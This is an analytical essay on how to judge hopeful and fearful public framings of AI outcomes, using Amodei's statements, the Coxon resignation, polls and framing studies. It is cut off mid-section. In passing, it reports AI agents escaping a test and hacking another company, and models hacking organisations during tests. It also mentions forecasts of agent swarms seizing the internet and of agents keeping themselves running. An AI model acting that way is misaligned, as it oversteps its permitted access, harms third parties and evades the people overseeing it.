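# How to judge whether optimistic or pessimistic public framings of AI outcomes are warranted

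## What is being judged when a statement about AI is called hopeful or alarmist?

Company heads, researchers, investors and politicians make public statements about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) that range from promises of cured diseases and rapid economic growth to warnings of mass unemployment and human extinction. Their opponents call these statements hype, alarmism or complacency. Such labels usually concern a statement's framing, meaning what it stresses and the words it uses, rather than the facts or probabilities it asserts. A framing is warranted if the evidence and reasoning available at the time justified it, whatever happened later.

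The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on the safety of its models, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called the talk of extinction nonsense, according to the summary at the top of Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes several factions with different goals and different assessments of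 the technology, and warns against reading the dispute as a clash of two sides.

### The six parts of a statement

A complete statement about the future of AI has six parts. Few public statements include all six, and listeners tend to fill in the missing parts themselves. Amodei's warning about office jobs, which he first made in May 2025 and repeated that September, is more complete than most.

| Part | Question | Amodei's warning about jobs |
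|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What will happen? | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10 to 20% |
| Probability | How likely is it? | Likely enough to justify a warning; no number |
| Date | By when? | Within one to five years |
| Conditions | If what else happens? | None in the short version that circulated |
| Value | How good or bad would it be, and for whom? | Bad for the workers who lose their jobs |
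| Action | What should people do? | Help workers adapt, provide for them, perhaps tax AI companies |

A critic who calls this warning alarmist could be disputing any row of the table. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, disputes the outcome. In a 2023 essay summarised by Texas Public Radio, he argued that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they eliminated. Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser who spoke at the same Washington event as Amodei, disputes the action. In Axios' account, *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he did not deny that AI would displace people, but said that government need not hold the hand of every displaced worker, because people and private firms are resourceful. His objection would stand even if every number in Amodei's forecast were correct.

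A reader can also accept a predicted outcome but dispute its date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. It gives a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years. A reader who shares that estimate may think Amodei is right about what AI will be able to do but expects employers to use it sooner than they will.

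Disagreement over value is harder to spot. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) wrote that he shared all of the observations and most of the concerns in Amodei's September 2026 essay on slowing down, but still felt strongly opposed to it. He worries most about AI's effect on people outside the companies that build it, far more than about any weapon. He and Amodei disagree mainly about which harms matter most, and evidence about extinction would not settle that.

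People who call a hopeful statement "naive" may likewise be disputing different parts of it. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei predicted a century's worth of scientific and medical progress and a much better world, "if we can get through this". One sceptic might doubt the progress, and another might accept it but doubt that we will get through. A third might ask who would benefit, since Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic's own data suggested wealthier countries and more skilled people stood to gain most. Flat dismissals also involve a judgement of probability. Someone who calls a warning nonsense is giving its outcome a very low probability, and should give reasons for that estimate just as someone who says 10% should.

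Two critics can use the same label for a statement about AI and mean different things, because the label doesn't identify what is at fault. When Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he meant the belief that doom is inevitable, a quasi-religious and sensational way of speaking, and calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. Those are faults of probability, wording and action, and a person may commit one without the others. Journalists, meanwhile, use "doomer" for anyone who warns of disaster, including Amodei, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* does. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi criticized Amodei's essay for not going far enough, writing that it acknowledges AI might kill everyone but avoids plain speech and measures that would require sacrifice. He and Amodei are closer on the danger than their language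 suggests, but they disagree strongly about what to do.

### One number put two ways, and a choice of what to stress

Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing states the same fact in different ways, as when a butcher labels meat 90% lean or 10% fat. Emphasis framing selects some facts or considerations and leaves others in the background.

An opinion column in The Irish Times is an almost perfect example of equivalence framing. The headline of *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the chance of death, and the summary under it gives the odds that humans will still exist by 2030, almost 90%. Each figure follows from the other by subtraction, so a reader who finds the headline alarmist and the summary reassuring is responding only to the wording, and neither version can be better supported than the other. The date deserves more suspicion than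 the wording. Hubinger gave his figure for the next decade, which runs to 2036, while Coxon spoke of the end of this decade. The headline appears to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, and a 10% risk over four years is a considerably stronger claim than a 10% risk over ten.

With emphasis framing, a listener cannot use subtraction to recover what the speaker left out. Amodei has written one long essay about the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and another about its risks, and somebody who read only one of them would misjudge his view. He complained to Chang that his forecasts about jobs "always get cut out of context to three seconds", without the uncertainty or the proposed remedies. Each clip may be accurate and still mislead. Judging an emphasis framing therefore requires asking what is missing and whether a listener who knew it would think differently.

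Sociologists use "frame" more broadly, for a whole scheme of interpretation. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals. They found three recurring debates: how developers make AI, what sort of mind (if any) it has, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also observe that people default to particular frames, which makes nuanced positions hard to promote. If they are right, the public may well take a carefully hedged statement as a simple one.

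### Dario Amodei's 25%

The most quoted number in this debate is Amodei's 25%. At the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked him for his "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios, Amodei said he hated the term, then answered, "I think there's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly." He gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

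A 25% chance of a very bad result leaves 75% for everything else, including middling results such as modest benefits, some damage, or a world much like the present one. Amodei assigned the whole 75% to a very good result. The hopeful half of his answer is therefore a second forecast, and a bold one, which the 25% does not imply. Perhaps he was speaking loosely on stage, but a person who quotes him should know that there are two claims to defend.

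News outlets reported the remark differently. Axios put the 25% in its headline and the 75% in the text. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* has the 25% in the headline and, directly below, a line saying that he is betting on the 75%. Both reports are fair but differ in emphasis. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* changes the outcome being forecast, a problem that has little to do with tone. Its headline attaches the 25% to job losses and security risks, but Amodei's forecast about jobs was separate, with its own dates and no such probability. The article also describes half of white-collar jobs vanishing, whereas Amodei had spoken of entry-level ones. A reader could therefore reject the article's claim without rejecting Amodei's.

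His wording has also changed. In an interview that Fortune (2023) published two years earlier, he first guessed that things would go really well, then added a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong. The numbers are not far apart, and the later version sounds much darker mainly because it opens with the danger. By June 2026 the summary attached to the Bloomberg interview put his estimate for "civilizational collapse" at 10 to 25%, and in September Axios listed his 25% beside other people's odds of extinction. Going wrong, going really badly, collapse and extinction are four different outcomes. A society can recover from a dreadful event but not from extinction. Of the six parts, the 2025 remark has a precise probability and a vague outcome, but no date or conditions.

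### Warranted and true

Suppose a surgeon has records of 1,000 patients much like her current one, and 900 of them recovered. She tells him he has a 90% chance of recovery, and he does not recover. Her forecast was still warranted because it matched the best evidence she had, which also suggested that about one in ten such patients would not recover. If she had told him he was certain to recover, that claim would have been unwarranted even if he had recovered.

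People who judge statements about AI only by the outcome tend to mistake sound warnings for alarmism and overconfident reassurance for wisdom. Suppose a speaker gives a 25% chance of disaster and that figure is exactly right. Three times out of four there will be no disaster, and the public will remember the speaker as an alarmist. Someone who said that disaster was impossible will look wise in those same cases. When hundreds of people make predictions, some will also be right by luck, and the outcome alone is not enough to distinguish them from those who reasoned well.

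Warnings are also hard to judge because they can change what happens. Amodei told Chang that the reason to warn about jobs is to let companies and governments respond. If they respond and unemployment stays low, we can't tell from that alone whether the warning was warranted. A speaker who claims credit for preventing the harm needs evidence that the precautions worked.

The date of the evidence matters for the same reason. Axios noted in September 2026 that AI systems had made large gains in autonomy and hacking ability within a year. Those gains are relevant to what a person should believe now, but they don't change how well founded a remark made in September 2025 was at the time.

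### What the numbers mean

A surgeon can estimate a risk by counting past patients, but there are no past cases of advanced AI to count, so a figure such as 10% for human extinction is a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is on a scale from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). Someone whose degree of belief is 10% should think the event about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Axios observed that people inside an AI company can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. Both interpretations are partly right, because the number does express uncertainty, but a person who sincerely holds it should also act as if the danger were that likely.

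A degree of belief is personal but not arbitrary. One way to check it is against the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in comparable past cases. Andreessen uses a base rate when he argues that AI probably won't cause lasting mass unemployment because earlier machines didn't. His argument is weakest in assuming that the earlier cases are comparable. Amodei replies, in effect, that when machines took over 90% of a job, workers became ten times more productive in the remaining 10%, but that AI may go on to take over nearly all of the job. If he is right, the earlier cases are not comparable to AI. Much of the dispute over jobs is about whether they are, and a long list of past inventions will not settle that by itself.

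Another check is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the events to which she gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. A hundred outcomes are much better evidence of the quality of her forecasts than one, and measures such as the Brier score can grade a long record. Good calibration on elections or product launches would give her some credibility about extinction, but it would not test the probability she assigns to extinction.

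Many of the most alarming statements are conditional forecasts, or predictions of what will happen if a stated condition holds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if developers build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A listener who ignores the two conditions in Christiano's statement hears a prediction of mass death that he did not make.

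Amodei has moved towards this form. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he said on CNN in September 2026 that a bare 10% "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He now prefers to speak of paths, with a very low risk on the right one and a risk that could be higher than 10% on the wrong one. An overall figure can be calculated from the risk on each path and the chance of taking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% on the good path and 22% on the bad one, and that the world has a 60% chance of taking the good path. The overall risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 22%, or 10%. If governments and companies then behave better than expected and the chance of the good path rises to 90%, the overall risk falls to 4%, even though the speaker's estimate of the risk on each path hasn't changed.

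Conditional forecasts are more informative for that reason, but they also let speakers avoid accountability more easily. An observer can check one directly only if its condition is met, and a speaker who never says which path is the right one can always say afterwards that the world took the wrong one. Amodei's forecast has some of this problem. He wants companies to slow down, but he also says that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology, and he does not say how slow is too slow.

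### Optimism about capability and optimism about consequences

The word "optimist" is also ambiguous, because a person can be optimistic about capability, expecting AI systems to become very powerful soon, but pessimistic about the consequences. Coxon is afraid precisely because he expects superhuman systems that can "revolutionise any field overnight". Amodei combines great hopes for medicine with his 25%. The "effective accelerationists", who want development to go as fast as possible, expect equally fast progress and welcome it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) pointed out that the hopeful and fearful camps both believed in the immense power of AI, and added that this belief flatters the people who build AI.

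Much of the reassurance comes from people who doubt that AI will change things quickly. Those who regard AI as a "normal technology" liken it to earlier inventions that took decades to spread, which leaves society time to adjust. They are pessimistic about AI's capabilities, at least by Silicon Valley's standards, but fairly calm about its consequences. Ronacher, by contrast, thinks AI agents are nowhere near breaking into computing infrastructure to keep themselves running, but he worries about what existing products do to their users.

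News of a sudden advance in AI therefore counts against the view of anyone who was calm because they expected slow progress. It does little to show whether Coxon or the accelerationists are right, since both expected such an advance.

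## How have AI leaders' hopeful and fearful statements been received?

Because Dario Amodei has written both hopeful and fearful essays, the reactions to his work are a useful place to start.

### Amodei's three essays

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), subtitled *How AI Could Transform the World for the Better*, describes what could go right. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, described a podcast interview in which Amodei gave a personal reason for his hope. His father died in 2006 of an illness, and only three or four years later its cure rate had risen from 50% to roughly 95%. Amodei sees AI as the only way to solve problems in biology that he felt were "beyond human scale".

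Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Axios, which received it in advance, called it a sequel to the 2024 essay. In it, Amodei imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that a competent security official would probably describe this to a head of state as the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He expects AI to reach that level within a year or two. He also warned of biological attacks that could kill millions, of governments that use AI to oppress their citizens, and of AI companies, which could use their products to brainwash their customers. He said he was still optimistic that humanity would come through, provided that AI leaders and governments were candid and took the threats more seriously.

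*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September 2026 and called for the industry to slow down. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press report, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could be able to seize control of the internet if companies did not put more time into safeguards. The essay stresses action, and its most alarming forecast is conditional and unusually near-term.

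Amodei sees no conflict between the hope and the fear. He told the podcast's host, Alex Kantrowitz, that he feels obliged to warn about the risks "because we can have such a good world if we get everything right". That is reasonable, since a person who expects a greater benefit also has more to lose.

### A doomer to some and a salesman to others

In the same interview Amodei said, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", and gave the example of someone complaining that he wants to slow things down. He said he was "one of the most bullish" people about how fast AI would improve, and that he and Anthropic had often explained its benefits better than people who call themselves optimists. He also called some doomers' argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and their position "intellectually and morally unserious".

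A little over a year later he was asking the industry to slow down. Anyone who had called him a doomer for wanting a slowdown could reasonably feel vindicated about the policy, but that doesn't mean the label was fair in 2025 or that he was wrong to change his mind. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations during tests. Learning something like that may change what a person recommends, even if he was sincere before.

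Amodei's quarrel with Jensen Huang of Nvidia was about motive as much as tone. Lichtenberg attributed to figures like Huang the claim that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". Nvidia answered that lobbying for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape in their own favour, would stifle innovation and make AI less safe.

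Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reported that Huang has also said Americans' lower trust in AI is contributing to an innovation gap in China's favor. A 2025 Stanford report found that over 80% of people in China held optimistic views of AI, compared with 39% of Americans. If Huang is right, frightening statements do harm even when the speaker is sincere, which would be a reason to make them carefully but not evidence that they are false.

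Other readers saw marketing in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and a call to action, because the steps Anthropic takes to prevent catastrophes also make its models more reliable, which business customers value. He said he was not accusing Amodei of insincerity. He also found the essay's remedies more newsworthy than some of its warnings, although the headlines concentrated on the loss of entry-level jobs. Amodei called for a progressive tax, perhaps one aimed at the profits of AI companies, and said that Anthropic's founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth.

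David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained that AI chiefs were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public" with their warnings. He was referring to several of them, including Alex Karp of the data-software company Palantir, who had predicted extreme disruption to society. Only 26% of the 1,000 voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively. Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI, but they disagreed about how to offer a more uplifting message. One former technology executive attributed the gloomy talk partly to fundraising and ego, while the head of a consultancy said that some executives saw it as genuine concern.

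Sam Altman of OpenAI has been described as both an optimist and a pessimist. In May 2023, he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Yet Lichtenberg contrasted Amodei's gloom with Altman and Huang's optimism, and Axios later listed Altman among those who had given bleak warnings. Altman also said that AI was unpopular but that people would someday pay for it as a utility, like water or electricity. Labeling such speakers optimists or pessimists is a poor guide to what they claim in any particular statement.

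### From a resignation to a call for slower development

A much less prominent person, Jacob Coxon, set off the largest reaction. Coxon, whom an essay in *Prospect* describes as a junior researcher, was 27 when he left Anthropic in September 2026. On X he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and gave his estimate of more than 10%. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work developing AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". The presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

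Amodei published his call for a slowdown three days later, and Altman agreed with the general idea that same weekend. Altman wrote that companies should start coordinating on safety without waiting for legislation. He added that pacing did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." He was endorsing a course of action without endorsing Coxon's forecast of death by the end of the decade.

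Prospect points out that Coxon's claim was not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of such an outcome in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Coxon's posts may have been a final straw for people who were already uneasy. Zvi, the blogger who had found Amodei's January essay too timid, describes a "preference cascade" in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The term usually means that people start to voice opinions they had kept to themselves once they see others doing so. He thinks the cascade sped up after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and reached a tipping point with the resignation.

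Hostile reactions followed. Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) quoted an Axios report that by late October even officials and legislators who favour AI wished its founders would "shut up and just build their products". The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, went further. Its *INVESTIGATION* alleged that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had planned the campaign for a slowdown and used Coxon's resignation for their own ends. Its evidence includes an open letter of 28 July in which 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Much of the case rests on shared funders, past jobs and political donations, but such links are common among people who support the same cause and have no bearing on whether the danger is real.

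### What the pollsters asked

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after the resignation. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but the public was also optimistic about scientific advances.

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development would be a good thing, 55% said, while 13% said it would be a bad thing and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. When respondents had to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and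 responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, contains the most detailed questions about survival and trust.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
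| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| The greater concern: people using AI to harm humanity, or AI agents doing so autonomously | People 52%, AI agents 33% |
| Effect of AI on the respondent's daily life | More harm than good 53%, more good than harm 34% |
| Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

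The figure 73% appears three times in these two polls, each time for a different opinion, so the results are easy to confuse. Only Quinnipiac's 73% refers to concern about human survival, and nearly half of those people were only "somewhat" concerned. People can also be very concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely, as a parent might be about a one-in-a-thousand danger to her child.

The pollster David Shor, whose results Zvi reproduced, did ask about likelihood, and found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival. Even this wording is loose, because a person might agree that AI "could pose a threat" while thinking extinction very unlikely.

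It is less clear that the events of September changed many minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of people who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. If the August poll also had a 3-point margin of error, the margin on the difference is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the rise could be chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected more harm than good, little changed since March.

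Attention to AI changed much more. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. The warnings most likely drew attention to a fear that many people already had.

### Sharing a fear while distrusting those who voice it

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

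People can consistently fear AI and distrust the leaders who warn about it. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant announces that it has a one in ten chance of exploding, and then keeps it running. His neighbours may well believe the warning and trust him less because of it. Distrust can also increase fear, since the danger depends partly on how careful the owner is. People who think AI companies are careless have more reason to worry about what those companies build, whatever their leaders say.

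Trust also involves more than sincerity. One person may answer "none at all" because she thinks AI leaders exaggerate the danger to attract investors. Another may give the same answer because she thinks they believe their warnings and is appalled that they continue anyway. Quinnipiac's poll records both answers the same way. To separate them, a pollster would have to ask whether respondents think AI leaders believe their own warnings.

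*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a question that comes somewhat closer. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, some 42% believed that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind when they built their models, while 33% believed they did. But the question was about developers' good will, and a person could doubt that and still think their warnings sincere.

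### Which messages move people

The same researchers also tested messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling, so they could not call everything important. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth.

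A message that comes last in such a ranking may still have an effect, since the ranking shows only that people preferred the others. A theme's score can also depend heavily on the wording of a single message. One line about an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. The researchers also openly want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation, so they were looking for messages that would stir people to act.

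Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction fail because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with such a message. The surge of interest in September 2026 counts against that strong claim. Their point about unfamiliar danger has held up better, and a later round of focus groups fits it well.

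Engagious, a consultancy, ran these groups with conservative and liberal men and women on four days in July and August 2026 to find arguments for safety rules that would persuade all of them. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and risks that had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real.

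This is weak evidence about cause. The groups were small and qualitative, and Engagious published no participant numbers. For the August round, Engagious also added an explicit acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have helped. Still, voters who distrust AI leaders would plausibly be more impressed by an event than by the leaders' opinions.

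Hopeful statements did badly in the same groups. Participants disbelieved many of the "miraculous claims" in an optimistic script about health, food production and the economy, and they did not accept that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious, a consultancy looking for arguments in favour of safety rules, called this the "opposition script" and had little reason to make it as persuasive as possible.

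The tone of a message can matter separately from its content. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which tested fearful, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk from AI against a control group in a sample of 1,200 Americans. Fearful appeals did most to raise people's sense of the risk and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. Hopeful appeals did most to raise support for regulation, because they also made people think that regulation would work. Both fear and hope made people more likely to read and talk about the subject.

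In Roniger's study, "hope" means hope that people can reduce the danger, so her results have little bearing on essays about the benefits of AI, such as *Machines of Loving Grace*. They suggest that *The Adolescence of Technology*, which proposes remedies along with its warnings, might win more support for rules than a warning alone would. But Roniger found it hard to make solid recommendations from one study.

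A live argument can also change people's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, presenting the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Both times, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

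The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 61% of participants didn't change their answer, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the people who changed their answer knew little about the subject.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | Participants | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
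| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Newcomers may have shifted most because they had the most to learn from a good argument, or because they were the least able to spot a bad one. The experts' results can't settle which, because the 20% who lowered their estimates were only two people. Confidence also rose most among those who had heard only a little, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. This calls for caution, because an hour of discussion might well give a newcomer reason to change her estimate of a very uncertain event, but little reason to feel much surer of it.

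Kestin and Soares acknowledge the other limits. Participants chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares, who was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. Their starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%. They were also more likely than two other groups to agree with the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed, compared with 70% of 1,001 American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

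### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics of fearful statements accept that AI is dangerous but think that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The British House of Lords made a similar point about policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, though it did not rule out catastrophe. Jack Stilgoe of University College London told *Prospect* readers that if governments build regulations around a "future fantasy", "we lose sight of where the real power lies". Such critics worry about harms including disinformation, lost jobs, the theft of creative work and data centres' energy use.

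*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the objection's prediction about psychology. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

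The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines were a distraction. The 0.12-point rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

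The second experiment produced one contrary result. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the result is arguably suggestive. But the third experiment, which was larger and repeated the question, found a small rise of 0.11 that was indistinguishable from zero. Together, the results make it unlikely that reading about extinction causes a large drop in concern about present harms. A small drop remains possible, as does a gradual one over years of such headlines, which experiments using a single reading could not detect.

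Distraction is also hard to detect with these ratings, because a person can give both extinction and disinformation nine out of ten. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for hearings, so attention to one risk can displace attention to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on the human-like language people use about AI, makes a similar distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, the choice of experts or regulators' attention.

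There is some evidence of how lawmakers have responded. Soares said that he used to struggle for their attention. After Coxon's resignation, a meeting he had planned with one member of Congress grew to include about six, who came in with questions, according to an account that Zvi quotes. Two days after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed July's incident, a congressman introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to The Stanford Review. In a passage quoted by Political Wire, Axios reported in October that AI leaders' focus on catastrophe and digital sentience was turning a complicated debate about regulation into "an impossible moral panic".

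This shows that talk of catastrophe can attract legislators' attention. Showing that it takes attention away from present harms would require comparing the bills, hearings and budgets for those harms before and after events such as Coxon's resignation, and these may also have grown. In Engagious' July groups, people supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and the consultancy's recommended script begins with jobs, privacy and harm to children.

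Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects instead to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to Prospect, she thinks journalists are too credulous towards people from the AI industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the standing of the person speaking, so they did not test her criticism.

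The polls only partly support Bender's complaint. The *Newsnight* presenter may have been credulous, but the public does not seem to be, since 45% of the people in Quinnipiac's poll had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies. Still, critics don't get heard just because the public distrusts these leaders, since even a viewer who disbelieves everything Amodei says about extinction has spent that time hearing about it.

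### Persuasive statements and warranted ones

All these studies measure how people respond to statements about AI, and none of them checks whether the statements are well supported. In October 2025, people found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction. That result can help campaigners choose a message, but it isn't evidence that mass unemployment is more likely than extinction. Public disbelief in AI's medical promises isn't evidence about medicine either, because how people react to a forecast can have little to do with how well founded it is.

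Engagious' groups come closest to an exception, since their participants were responding to a real event. The Hugging Face incident is relevant evidence about AI, and people were right to take it into account. But how horrified they were doesn't indicate how much we can learn from the incident about the risk of extinction. They would presumably have been just as horrified by an invented story if they had believed it.

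## Does a speaker's interest discredit the claim?

Critics who distrust AI companies' warnings usually say the companies want to advertise the power of their products, win rules that burden their rivals, or divert attention from harms they already cause. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that AI leaders want to slow down because they are tired of spending heavily on a race nobody can win.

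### What a company might gain from frightening people

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism or warnings that advertise a technology by exaggerating its power. Vice, which had him on a podcast, applied the term to talk of an AI that fires all the nuclear weapons or turns everybody into paperclips.

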